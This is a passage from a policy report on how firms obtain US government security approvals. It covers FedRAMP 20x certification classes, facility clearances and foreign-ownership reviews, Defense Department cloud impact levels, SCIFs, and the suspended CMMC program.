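| A | August 3, 2026 | Optional before applying, but the firm needs a recent outside assessment such as SOC 2 Type II | Optional | Optional |
| B | August 31, 2026 | Required | At least 1 recommended | Recommended |
| C | August 31, 2026 | Required | At least 2 | At least 6 months |
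| D | Planned for 2027 | Required | At least 4 | At least 18 months |

According to FedRAMP, the classes show how much information the provider supplies, so that agencies can judge the risk for themselves. A higher class does not mean that a product is more secure. Each class adds requirements to those of the class below it, and a provider has to submit a new application to move up.

A firm can enter Class A with an assessment it may already have, usually a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Many software companies get one because their commercial customers ask for it. FedRAMP also accepts its own older readiness assessments and those of GovRAMP, a similar program for state and local governments. The firm must have completed the assessment within the past 12 months.

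The SOC 2 report alone is not enough. FedRAMP (2026) requires Class A applicants to explain how they meet seven indicators, including the one on sign-in, without simply pointing to the report. Applicants must also follow rules on reporting incidents, finding vulnerabilities and sharing evidence with agencies.

FedRAMP created Class A because agencies were already approving small trials outside FedRAMP, which meant other agencies couldn't reuse the work. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) acknowledged concerns about the quality of SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP accepted this weaker evidence because Class A was intended for trials with little or no risk, and a provider would need a full FedRAMP assessment before agencies used the service more widely.

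Besides the 12-month limit that starts with the first federal customer, FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) sets a second deadline. Providers must schedule an assessment for Class B, C or D within two years of their first listing. FedRAMP said in March 2026 that this deadline would cover Class A services too. If so, a firm that never finds a federal customer has about two years before it must commit to a full assessment or give up.

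The provider also needs some prospect of federal use before it applies. FedRAMP lists only services that agencies would use directly or as part of another service, so a company that wants certification only to satisfy private customers doesn't qualify. This requirement is much easier to meet than finding a sponsor, because no official has to sign anything.

### Temporary routes for firms that lost a sponsor

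Some firms had already paid for much of a Rev5 review when their sponsors dropped out during the federal contract cuts of 2025 and early 2026. FedRAMP opened two temporary routes for such firms on August 10, 2026, so that they could finish without an agency. The conditions in FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* are narrow. Each depends on something that happened between January 2025 and March 2026:

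- For the Lost Sponsor route, the provider lost its sponsor after FedRAMP had listed it as In Process, or completed a full assessment under an informal agreement with an agency.
- For the Ready Conversion route, the provider completed a readiness assessment or obtained the FedRAMP Ready listing.

Both routes lead only to Class B or C, and both close on June 11, 2027, with the rest of the Rev5 path. Firms that use them must make their evidence comply with the new rules by February 19, 2027. They can't also seek a 20x certification for the same service.

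The routes only help firms affected by one bad period. A provider whose sponsor left in 2024 gets no help unless it later met one of the conditions, and would have to find another agency or start again with 20x. Some of what it had already paid for, such as better encryption and fewer vulnerabilities, would still be useful, but its written security plan would be much less so.

### Certifications by November 2026

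On November 3, 2026, seven services had Class A certifications and one, from the AI search company Perplexity, had a full Class C certification (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, FedScoop, 2026). Another 12 services held pilot Class B certifications, and more than a dozen, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, held pilot Class C certifications. No service had yet earned a full Class B or Class D certification. Nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process.

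The new path is fast once a firm is ready. The first Class A certifications came in August, the month applications opened. FedRAMP announced Perplexity's certification on November 2, nine weeks after it began accepting Class C applications. New providers on the Rev5 path in 2024 faced a process of two to three years, although that figure includes preparation time, which the nine weeks leave out.

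No public figures appear to exist on what a small firm has spent to get through 20x, or on how long it needed to prepare. FedRAMP planned to collect assessment prices, which would have supplied some of this data, but abandoned the plan. Secureframe, a compliance software company, passed both pilots, but its product automates this kind of work, so even a detailed account of its costs would be a poor guide to what other firms would spend. Several of the best-known companies in the 20x process, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cisco, are large and could have paid for the old process.

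It is also unclear how much business a 20x certification brings. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but admits it lacks the data to show this in its Marketplace. In July 2026 FedRAMP also stopped publishing how many agencies reuse each product's approval. A firm trying to estimate its federal sales therefore has less information than it did a year earlier.

### What agencies still decide

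Each agency must still issue its own ATO before it uses a 20x-certified service. But it no longer has to take the provider through the whole FedRAMP process first, which largely removes the old reason to wait for another agency to sponsor. In 2025 more than 200 authorizing officials were working with Rev5 processes, and an agency's first 20x review may take longer while its security staff learn to read a new kind of package. FedRAMP seems to have recognized the problem. Its revised plans for the next phase of 20x put more emphasis on helping agencies review and authorize certified services, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), an update from Lazarus Alliance, which sells compliance services.

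An agency can also choose when in a purchase to ask for security approval. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) changed its practice on July 28, 2026, when a senior technology official told VA offices in *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) that their requests for bids must not state or imply that a company needs existing FedRAMP certification to compete or win. OMB policy lets agencies set that condition when enough vendors can meet it, so the VA went further than the policy required.

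A company can now win a VA contract without certification, but it can't operate the service until the VA issues its own ATO. After the award, the VA expects a security assessment report, diagrams of how data moves through the system, an inventory of its components and vulnerability scan results. A provider using 20x also reports its progress on the indicators.

Whether certification comes before or after the award matters most to a firm with little cash. If a contract requires bidders to be certified when they bid, every bidder has to pay for certification, and all but one may lose. Under the VA's approach, a losing bidder may have spent nothing on a federal assessment, and the winner can show its investors a signed contract.

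The winner still has to move quickly. FedScoop's *VA won’t require existing FedRAMP certification for cloud contracts, memo reveals* (2026) reported that the VA could grant the ATO in 60 days, but a company that has to hire an assessor and rebuild part of its product would struggle to be ready by then. Small bidders may therefore need to do much of the work before they know whether they have won. The memo also doesn't stop officials from favoring a bidder that can start sooner. M-24-15 still requires agencies to obtain FedRAMP approval for the services it covers, so a winning firm will probably need certification eventually. The VA said it would keep complying with OMB's policies, but it gave no deadline for certification after the award.

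### Engineering and assessment costs

A provider without a sponsor still has to secure its product, and the 20x path adds work of its own. After Phase 1, FedRAMP concluded that providers would need to involve their engineers heavily. Coalfire, an assessment firm, similarly advises providers in *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026) to automate their evidence, reporting and vulnerability management, and to plan for the staff who will maintain all this after certification. A-LIGN's *Your FedRAMP Certification Profile* describes continuous monitoring as one of the largest operational investments for many providers. Both companies profit when the process looks difficult, but FedRAMP's own rules do require the checks to keep running.

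The 20x path may therefore move costs from the application to the years that follow, which could cancel any upfront saving. In the Rev5 example, a firm certain of approval needed $1.43 million in federal sales a year to break even. Real figures for 20x are not available, but suppose it cut the upfront cost from $1.5 million to $0.5 million and raised yearly upkeep from $0.5 million to $0.83 million. The firm would need almost exactly the same sales.

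The same shift would help a firm that doubts it will be approved. If its chance is one in two, the annual sales it needs fall from $2.14 million to $1.67 million, because it risks less money before it learns the outcome. Class A reduces that risk further, since a firm with a SOC 2 report can test federal demand before it pays for a full assessment. But Coalfire warns that Class A suits few firms whose buyers already require Class C or whose first customers are in the Defense Department.

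Firms that run their own servers face a different obstacle. FedRAMP designed 20x around services hosted on infrastructure or platforms that already had Rev5 approval, which in practice makes most applicants customers of an established cloud provider. It plans to write rules for self-hosted services in 2027. It proposed to discuss those rules directly only with self-hosted or partly self-hosted providers that already have a Rev5 Class C or D certification and at least 15 recorded agency uses. Everyone else can comment in writing. FedRAMP reasonably wants advice from experienced companies, but the proposal would give established providers a more direct say in rules that newcomers will have to meet.

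### The gap at Class D

The most sensitive unclassified work remains closed to firms without a sponsor. In 2026, firms could obtain Class D certification only through the Rev5 path with an agency sponsor.

FedRAMP doesn't expect many commercial products to qualify when 20x Class D opens. *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposed that a service should first hold Class C for six months without needing corrective action. Providers would also have to give agencies more engineering help and meet new indicators on foreign ownership, control or influence. FedRAMP planned to admit at most ten companies to the pilot.

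The pilot was due to begin in December 2026, but in November FedRAMP delayed it until January 2027 and extended the development phase until at least June. If the 20x version of Class D is not open when Rev5 applications end on June 11, 2027, new providers will have no way to apply for Class D, even with a sponsor. FedRAMP may avoid this by moving one of the dates. It expected to publish a new timetable by mid-December 2026.

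### FedRAMP's staff and budget

For 20x, FedRAMP does the government's main review itself instead of relying on sponsoring agencies, so its staffing can limit how many firms it can certify. The Joint Authorization Board had the same weakness. Automated evidence should let each reviewer handle far more firms, but someone still has to judge whether a provider's checks measure the right things.

FedRAMP entered fiscal 2026 with nearly ten full-time jobs unfilled and a federal hiring freeze in place. It called hiring and keeping qualified staff the biggest risk to the program. According to FedRAMP, by July 2026 a significant part of its federal team were former fellows of the U.S. Digital Corps, a government program for technologists early in their careers. FedRAMP aims to decide on qualified applications within 30 days and talks of eventually certifying thousands of services.

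FedRAMP cleared the Rev5 backlog by setting almost everything else aside. It can't do that indefinitely, because it also has to run pilots, rewrite rules and oversee the services it has already certified. Because so much of the review now happens in one office, an interruption there affects every applicant. For six weeks during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, FedRAMP couldn't meet with providers to continue the pilot reviews.

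## Getting a facility security clearance

FedRAMP has stopped requiring a sponsor for most new applicants, but a company still needs one to get a facility clearance. Under 32 CFR 117.9(a)(10), a company cannot apply for its own clearance. Jones notes that this provision has not changed since February 2021.

### Who can sponsor a company

The sponsor, either a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor, must show that the company needs access to classified information for government work. The usual evidence is DD Form 254, which describes the classified information a contract involves and how the contractor must protect it. Wanting to enter the defense market does not count as a need, nor does a contract that requires only background checks or entry to a military base. DCSA discontinues packages based on such contracts.

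The regulation, as published in the eCFR, allows a company to be sponsored as soon as it needs classified access to take part, even during bidding. But according to the companies in MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), agencies rarely provide DD Form 254 before they award the contract. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, collected accounts from 105 organizations for the Pentagon. Only five were new to defense work, so the findings mostly reflect organizations that had already entered the defense market.

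Six interviewees told MITRE that contracting staff were not prepared to sponsor companies or did not know how. They said this was because officials were too busy, had no training or preferred to leave the job to large contractors. One company said it drafted the DD Form 254 for the officials and still went through four to six versions over weeks or months.

A company can often bid without a clearance. Jones cites a rule that lets prospective subcontractors receive and bid on a solicitation if they need no classified access before the award. But the winner cannot begin the classified work until DCSA grants it a clearance, so a buyer in a hurry has good reason to choose a bidder that is already cleared.

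An uncleared firm can't solve this by winning the main contract and handing the classified part to a cleared partner. The prime contractor, which holds the main contract, needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only they will see classified information.

### When the sponsor is also a competitor

If no agency will sponsor it, a newcomer has to find a cleared contractor that will, often a larger company in the same market. Interviewees told MITRE that prime contractors understand the process better than agencies do and can coach a newcomer through it. But smaller companies said primes prefer subcontractors that are already cleared. They also said a sponsored firm accepts a lower profit margin and may have to give the prime access to its proprietary information.

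Jones points out that if a prospective subcontractor lacks the clearance it needs, the prime contractor must ask the government to start the clearance process. This helps a firm that the prime already wants to use, but the prime can avoid the duty by choosing a cleared firm instead.

Suppose a newcomer's product would save a prime contractor $400,000 on a contract, but waiting for the newcomer's clearance would cost the prime $250,000. Sponsoring the newcomer would leave the prime $150,000 better off. But if the newcomer, once cleared, would also compete for later contracts and cost the prime $300,000 in profit, sponsorship would leave the prime $150,000 worse off, even though the government would benefit from the extra competition. The firms most able to compete with a prime may therefore find it hardest to get the prime's help.

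There is little evidence that primes behave this way, and most of it comes from anonymous interviews, including one person's remark to MITRE that "gate-keeping and retribution is real with primes". MITRE recommended studying the problem further. In its questionnaires, 60 percent of academic institutions preferred the government as their main or only sponsor, compared with 30 percent of small and medium-sized businesses.

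A company can still depend on its sponsor after it gets its clearance. DCSA can end a clearance when the holder no longer needs classified access, so a firm whose only classified work comes from its sponsor could lose its clearance along with the subcontract. The firm also can't advertise its clearance to find other customers, whereas FedRAMP lists certified services in a public Marketplace.

### From the sponsor's request to a decision

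DCSA first reviews the sponsor's request. Common reasons for rejection include an incorrect DD Form 254 and no genuine need for classified access, according to a 2022 DCSA briefing that Jones describes. If DCSA accepts the request, its online system sends the company a welcome email. The email starts two deadlines, both counted in calendar days.

Before it starts the process, the company should have a CAGE code, which identifies it as a government supplier. By day 20, it must submit its ownership and governance papers, including a chart of the companies that own it, a list of its key management personnel (KMP) and the SF 328, a form on its foreign interests.

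Every company must fill three key positions:

- The senior management official is the executive in overall charge.
- The facility security officer runs the security program.
- The insider threat program senior official oversees efforts to detect employees who might misuse their access.

All three must hold personal clearances, but one person can fill more than one position. In a very small firm, the founder might fill all three. Other owners, directors and officers also count as KMP if they can influence the company's management or its classified work. This can include an investor who has a board veto but takes no part in daily business. DCSA decides which of these people need clearances and which the board can formally exclude from classified information.

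By day 45, the company must submit investigation requests and fingerprints for the managers who need clearances. It can't do so until DCSA has reviewed the day-20 papers and opened the requests, so a delay at DCSA could contribute to a missed deadline. Jones advises companies to call DCSA if it hasn't opened the requests by about day 30.

DCSA then investigates the managers and may grant the company an interim clearance in the meantime. A final clearance lasts until DCSA ends or revokes it. The government charges no fee, so the company pays only for its own staff, its lawyers and compliance with the security rules.

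### How long a clearance takes

DCSA does not publish a processing time, and the day counts that circulate online come from vendors' blogs, according to Jones.

The best current evidence of how long the process takes is the time needed to clear individual contractors. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, a Secret clearance took 156 days and a Top Secret clearance took 227, excluding the slowest 10 percent of cases, according to DCSA figures in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). At that pace, if a company submitted its managers' requests on day 45, they would have their clearances around day 201 for Secret or day 272 for Top Secret. This is only a rough guide to the whole process because it leaves out the time before DCSA accepts the sponsor's request and any delay from returned papers.

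A company whose managers already hold active clearances can avoid most of this wait. The process therefore favors founders who recently left the military or a defense contractor. According to the DCSA handbook that Jones cites, a manager who has been without a clearance for more than 24 months has to apply again.

Government shutdowns can also interrupt the process. On October 31, 2025, a month into a shutdown, DCSA (2025) told contractors that it would begin processing facility clearances for companies supporting "excepted activities", meaning work that could continue without new funding.

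Jones reports, from DCSA's fiscal 2027 budget justification, that the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending. Earlier counts of pending cases were 307 and 482. The shorter queue is encouraging, but it doesn't show how long a typical company waited. A queue can also shrink because fewer companies apply or because DCSA sends more packages back.

### Why so many packages fail

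DCSA has published three failure rates that are easy to confuse. The table lists the rates as Jones reports them, from a DCSA memo that took effect on March 1, 2023, and DCSA's December 2025 newsletter.

| DCSA document | What it counted | Result | Average submissions per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 memo | Sponsorship packages | 53% rejected | 1.93 |
| 2023 memo | Packages for a first clearance or an upgrade | 70% rejected | 2.5 |
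| December 2025 newsletter | Roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year | 67% returned as incomplete | Not given |

The 67 percent in 2025 does not show an improvement on the 70 percent in 2023, because DCSA can return a package for correction without rejecting it, and the later figure combines types of package that the memo counted separately. All three figures are far above the 15 percent rejection rate that DCSA set as its target in 2023.

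If every submission had a 70 percent chance of rejection, a package would need an average of 3.3 submissions to succeed. The actual average of 2.5 may mean that companies learned from their first rejection, but it could also mean that some gave up. DCSA discontinues a clearance package if the company resubmits it with the same defects, although the sponsorship remains valid.

DCSA and the companies blame each other, and both seem partly right. DCSA's newsletter listed three common problems: faulty ownership charts, inadequate answers on the SF 328, and KMP lists that contradicted the company's governance documents. Some companies sent a chart of their employees when DCSA wanted a chart of their corporate owners. Companies told MITRE that DCSA pointed out errors a few at a time, so they would fix one set and then learn of more. MITRE found that this mainly hurt small firms and newcomers, because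 large contractors prepare such packages routinely.

One company went through the entire approval process a second time because it didn't recognize the term "FCL". It already had an equivalent approval through an intelligence organization when a military department asked for its FCL, and the regulation tells agencies not to duplicate one another's work.

### A startup with a foreign investor

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) can add months or years to the process. For example, a US startup that has sold 15 percent of its shares to a foreign venture capital fund and given the fund a board seat has to disclose this on the SF 328, along with other foreign interests such as contracts.

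Companies in MITRE's study took between 3 and 300 hours to complete the newest version of the form, with an average of 138. Information from venture funds was especially hard to get because they often consider it private. Some companies asked their investors to talk to DCSA directly, which caused further delay. One company had identified every owner with at least 1 percent, and DCSA still asked it for more information.

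If DCSA finds that the investor poses a risk, the company has to reduce that risk before it can get a clearance. The regulation provides several ways to do this, and the choice depends mainly on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Instrument | Foreign investor's position | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | No right to a board seat | The board formally bars the investor from classified information |
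| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no effective control of the company | The investor keeps its seat, while cleared US citizens on the board oversee security |
| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | The investor keeps a voice in the business under stricter controls, and the company may need further approval for the most sensitive information |
| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | The foreign owner gives most of its voting rights to cleared US citizens |

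The startup in the example would probably need a security control agreement. The fund could keep its board seat, but its representative could not take part in classified matters. The startup would also have to appoint an outside director approved by DCSA. Founders may find it awkward to bring a stranger onto a small board.

According to MITRE's data, the review took 40 weeks on average from submission of the SF 328 to final approval. Three interviewees said it took about two years. A company can sometimes start work under interim terms, but these are often stricter than the final agreement. Interim terms prevented one company from getting commercial technology from its own parent for more than a year.

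Startups raise money often, so their ownership is also likely to change during the process. Once a company submits a change in DCSA's online system, the system blocks further changes until DCSA approves the first, which can take from a few days to more than a year. Some companies therefore wait and report several changes at once, which leaves DCSA with outdated information about who owns them. At an advisory committee meeting in March 2026, a participant asked DCSA to give companies more than 30 days to report significant foreign ownership changes, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026).

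Companies with foreign investment can still be cleared. One expert in MITRE's study estimated that about 3 percent of the roughly 10,000 cleared companies operate under FOCI measures. Interviewees did not consistently describe FOCI as a main barrier to entry, and they generally accepted that the risk was real. They complained about delays and about buyers who remained wary even after DCSA had approved the safeguards. On some contract forms, a company can state only whether it is foreign-owned, not that it has dealt with the risk. These accounts come largely from companies that completed the process. A startup could also turn down foreign money to avoid the process, and a count of cleared companies would not show that.

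### Foreign ownership reviews for unclassified work

Similar reviews may soon apply to companies that never handle classified information. On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed a rule that would require foreign ownership disclosures for unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million, according to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026). Congress had called for such reviews in Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. The rule was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 6, 2026.

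Bidders would send the SF 328 to DCSA before the award. According to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), the department could award the contract only if it found no foreign ownership risk or if the company agreed to carry out safeguards within 90 days of the award. That deadline could be difficult to meet, since companies told MITRE that they often waited several months, and sometimes more than two years, for DCSA to sign agreements it had already negotiated.

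Commercial products and services would be exempt unless the department specifically decided to include them, according to Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026). A startup that sells the same software to everyone might therefore avoid the review, while one that builds a custom system for the military probably would not. Lawyers and procurement groups complained that the exemption was unclear and that the rule could delay purchases, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*.

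The rule could also slow down ordinary clearances. It would affect more than 37,000 entities, a nearly 20-fold expansion, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Before the department published the proposal, companies told MITRE they feared that Section 847 would overwhelm DCSA and leave it less time for companies doing classified work. MITRE recommended that DCSA treat companies with a clearance in good standing as already qualified. This would reduce the workload, but it would give established contractors another advantage over newcomers.

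### The contract-sponsorship paradox

*Industrial Security as A Barrier to Non-Traditional Vendor Participation* (Astafan, Browning and colleagues, 2023) describes a "contract-sponsorship paradox" in which a company often needs a contract to get a sponsor for a clearance, but may need a clearance just to read the government's request for bids. The researchers, four military officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed government security experts and companies with five to 80,000 employees.

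The study is useful for understanding the problem but not for measuring it. The researchers found participants through a "trusted network", and they name only eight companies. One, Collins Aerospace, is a large, established contractor. Two others, Nooks and MetaSCIF, provide access to classified facilities, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. The network did include companies that had abandoned the process, a group that most of the other evidence leaves out.

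A sponsor can act during bidding, and a company can often bid on unclassified requests without a clearance, so the regulation itself doesn't create a complete circle. The problem is worst when the request for bids is classified or when officials wait until the award to prepare DD Form 254. Interviewees described the same circle to MITRE two years later. One defense technology company said it could not clear its key managers without a DD Form 254, but agencies often left it off the list of bidders because it had no cleared managers.

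Astafan and colleagues put the average salary of a facility security officer at about $86,000 a year, which would be a large expense for a five-person firm. But a firm that size can give the job to an existing employee, so the main burden may be that person's time. The official instructions were spread across four websites and 18 guides. Companies also needed a digital certificate, which cost only about $185 a year, but those that applied for it late often had to request an extension of 14 to 21 business days.

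The researchers proposed removing the separate sponsorship step and letting companies submit DD Form 254 themselves, which they estimated would save 15 to 30 business days. This change would reduce the paperwork but leave most of the paradox in place, since a company would still need an agency or a prime contractor to give it the form.

### Ways to break the circle

An interim clearance helps a company that already has a sponsor start sooner. DCSA grants one at its sole discretion. Under the handbook that Jones cites, the company must have no unresolved foreign ownership problem, and its key managers must have at least interim clearances. The startup with the foreign investor could not qualify until it had dealt with the investor's influence. DCSA withdraws the company's interim clearance if a key manager loses a temporary clearance but stays in the position.

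Astafan and colleagues wanted Congress to use the annual defense authorization act to expand interim clearances during bidding. In July 2026 the regulation still left interim clearances entirely to DCSA. MITRE concluded that new legislation was mostly unnecessary because the problems rarely came from gaps in the law. It recommended that the Defense Department instruct officials to prepare DD Form 254 before asking for bids and to sponsor more small companies directly. This would cost little and might help more firms than any special program, but it depends on contracting officers who, according to MITRE, often lack time or training.

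A limited clearance covers a single contract or another narrowly defined need. Only a government agency can request one, and it must show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. The company must still meet the usual requirements, and it can't use the clearance with other agencies. This may help an agency that urgently wants one company's product, but it doesn't help a company that no agency wants to sponsor.

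Better software could reduce the number of failed packages. Astafan and colleagues proposed a program called TurboFCL that would guide companies through the forms in plain language, much like tax software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, later paid two companies to build prototypes under that name and planned to test them in 2026. DCSA is also replacing its online system, but according to Jones, GAO reported that the part for facility clearances was not due until fiscal 2028.

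Some programs let people from uncleared companies take part in classified discussions. The Defense Department's Enhanced Security Program, which dates from 2022, does this for selected experts and executives. None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it. When they learned about it, they said it would be of little use because it stopped at Secret and most of the relevant work was Top Secret. MITRE recommended raising the limit and letting participants read and answer classified requests for bids.

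DARPA's BRIDGES pilot deals with the paradox more directly, because the government sponsors companies before they win a classified contract. According to Astafan and colleagues (2023), companies that did not usually work with the government submitted short proposals on topics the government had chosen. DARPA invited the best applicants to join a consortium, sponsored their facility clearances, and gave them access to classified workspaces and networks. Members also met government staff every quarter for classified discussions.

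Under BRIDGES, companies compete on their ideas instead of searching for a sponsor, which is fairer to firms without government contacts. But a company whose work doesn't fit one of the program's topics can't take part, and membership does not guarantee a contract. There appear to be no public figures on how many members DARPA has cleared or how many later won classified work, so it is hard to judge whether the program should expand.

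The government could go further and let any company apply, as FedRAMP now does. A Department of Homeland Security program already lets some infrastructure firms apply without a contract. Companies would still see only what their employees had a need to know. But the government pays for the investigations, and sponsorship limits their number. Without sponsors, DCSA could spend much of its time on companies that never win classified work. It could charge a fee to discourage weak applicants, but that would add a cost for the small firms that open applications were supposed to help.

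## Meeting the further requirements of defense work

A facility clearance makes a company eligible for access to classified information, but the company needs separate approvals, often from different offices, to keep that information on its premises or run software on a classified network. Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) must also protect their own computers under a program that the Defense Department partly suspended in July 2026. The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so its recent announcements use that name.

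### From a civilian agency to a Secret network

Suppose a company sells cloud software for tracking spare parts. A civilian agency already uses it under a FedRAMP certification and an ATO, and an Air Force office wants it too. The further requirements depend on the information the office will put into the software. The Defense Department sorts cloud services into four impact levels (IL), numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because it merged levels 1 and 3 into the others.

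| Level | Information | FedRAMP work that counts | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other unclassified information that is not CUI | Moderate is enough | The Air Force office's own ATO |
| IL4 | CUI, such as personnel files and export-controlled technical data | Moderate, plus defense requirements | A provisional authorization, an ATO and permission to connect to the department's unclassified network |
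| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | High, plus defense requirements | The same approvals, to a higher standard |
| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret | High, plus further defense requirements | A provisional authorization and ATO for a separate Secret version, permission to connect to the Secret network, a facility clearance and cleared staff |

The levels and the FedRAMP column follow Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026), TrustAtlas' *DoD Impact Levels (IL4 / IL5 / IL6)* and Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. All three use FedRAMP's old labels. Moderate is now Class C and High is Class D.

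The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, grants the provisional authorization after a provider shows that its service meets the requirements in the department's cloud security guide. The authorization saves each defense office from going through a full approval process on its own, much as FedRAMP certification does for agencies across government, but the office still has to issue an ATO.

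A defense office that wants a service has traditionally had to sponsor it for a provisional authorization. A company without a sponsor can therefore reach IL2 at best through the 20x path. The spare-parts company would still need a sponsor to hold CUI for the Air Force.

Above IL2, the company can reuse much of its FedRAMP evidence but not the authorization decision. DISA starts from the FedRAMP assessment and checks the added defense requirements. The current edition of the guide dates from December 2025, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, and has one part for providers and another for the defense offices that use their services. The assessment firm Schellman notes that customers may draw on their own part when they decide what to require of a provider, so a provider that reads only its own part could miss a requirement.

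The delay in opening Class D under 20x could also become a problem for defense suppliers, because IL5 and IL6 build on that level.

An authorization can also impose conditions on the buyer. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* states that defense customers of its main cloud service must use a particular set of controls and one of two higher support plans.

### What changes at IL6

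The step to IL6 is the largest because the company has to run a second copy of its product rather than add controls to the existing one. The second copy must sit on infrastructure that is isolated from the internet and connected to SIPRNet, the department's network for information up to Secret. The engineers who run it need clearances and must transfer each software update to it through an approved process, which slows releases.

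Most small firms cannot build such infrastructure, but a few large providers already have it. Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* (2025) lists Amazon Web Services' Secret Region with a provisional authorization at IL6. The listing covers only infrastructure, whereas Amazon's IL5 listing also covers platforms and software. A company that rents space in the Secret Region would still need approval for its own software.

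Clearing a company's engineers can take as long as clearing the company. The regulation in the eCFR lets a company put forward employees who need classified access to prepare a bid or negotiate a contract, and the government processes their clearances at the same time as the company's. The company's clearance doesn't have to wait for theirs unless they hold one of the three key positions. Processing the clearances together can save months, but only for a company that already has a sponsor.

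### Keeping classified material in the office

Once the software is running, the Air Force might want to send the company a Secret list of bases that are short of parts. The company can keep the list in its own office only if the government requires it to hold the material and DCSA approves its safeguards. For a few Secret papers, an approved safe and rules about who may open it can be enough. A computer that processes classified information needs its own authorization.

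A cleared company without approval to store classified material can still work at a government site or in another contractor's approved space. This suits a firm that sends two engineers to a base much better than a software company, whose engineers may need classified data every day to find faults.

The approvals depend on each other. If DCSA ends or revokes the company's clearance, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. DCSA can also invalidate a clearance, which bars the company from bidding on new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the government customer agrees.

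### Building or sharing a SCIF

A company needs a SCIF to handle sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. Secret work doesn't normally require one. An intelligence agency official, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency for defense contractors, accredits the room under Intelligence Community Directive 705, a common standard that covers walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing. Some rooms also need shielding against electronic signals.

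The company first needs a government customer that will support the request. The accrediting official reviews the plans before construction and inspects the finished room before anyone may use it. A firm that builds before it finds a customer risks having to rebuild the room or being left with an expensive office that it can't use for classified work.

Sharing a SCIF avoids most of the construction cost. A second program can use an accredited SCIF under a co-use agreement if the responsible officials approve. A small firm might borrow a room from its government customer or prime contractor, or rent one from a company such as Nooks. The firm still needs its own clearance, cleared employees and permission for its program to use the room.

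Astafan and colleagues found that the capital needed for classified work often pushes small businesses to operate under prime contractors and use their clearances and facilities. They argued that this stifles independent innovation. A commercial shared room could reduce the dependence because the landlord doesn't compete for the same contracts. It also replaces a large upfront expense with rent, which matters to a firm that might lose its only classified contract. But the firm needs a suitable room near its staff, and a room with space for visitors may not have space for the firm's own equipment.

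### What CMMC checks

Impact levels apply to the cloud service that the government uses, while the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to the contractor's own systems. If the Air Force emails export-controlled drawings to the spare-parts company, the company's email and laptops now hold CUI, even though its product runs in an authorized cloud.

Contractors that handle CUI have had to follow a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, since 2017, and CMMC was meant to check whether they do. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 review as one reason for checking. The Defense Department's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found that all ten violated the standard. Ten firms are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result casts doubt on a system that relies on contractors to report their own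 compliance.

CMMC has three levels:

- Level 1 is for contract information that isn't CUI but isn't meant for the public. The company assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements and must meet all of them.
- Level 2 is for CUI and covers the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2. A self-assessment lasts three years, but it lapses if the company fails to affirm each year that it still complies. The company can pass conditionally with some gaps if it closes them within 180 days.
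- Level 3 adds protections for high-priority programs that face sophisticated attackers, and the government does the assessment.

The details of the self-assessments come from the rules the Department of War has kept in force. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt from CMMC.

Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessment. Phase II, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required many contractors handling CUI to get an outside assessment before they could win a covered contract. According to Secureframe, the department estimated that 93 percent of organizations handling CUI would have needed an outside assessment at Level 2, 5 percent a self-assessment, and 2 percent a government assessment at Level 3.

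The Department of War suspended CMMC Phase II and all later phases on July 13, 2026, before Phase II began. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs." Self-assessments continue, and the government still assesses selected contractors. According to Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), a memo told officials to remove outside-assessment and Level 3 requirements from solicitations and contracts that already included them.

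### What compliance costs a small firm

According to CSIS, the Defense Department estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation, paperwork and staff time. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance as high as $594,000.

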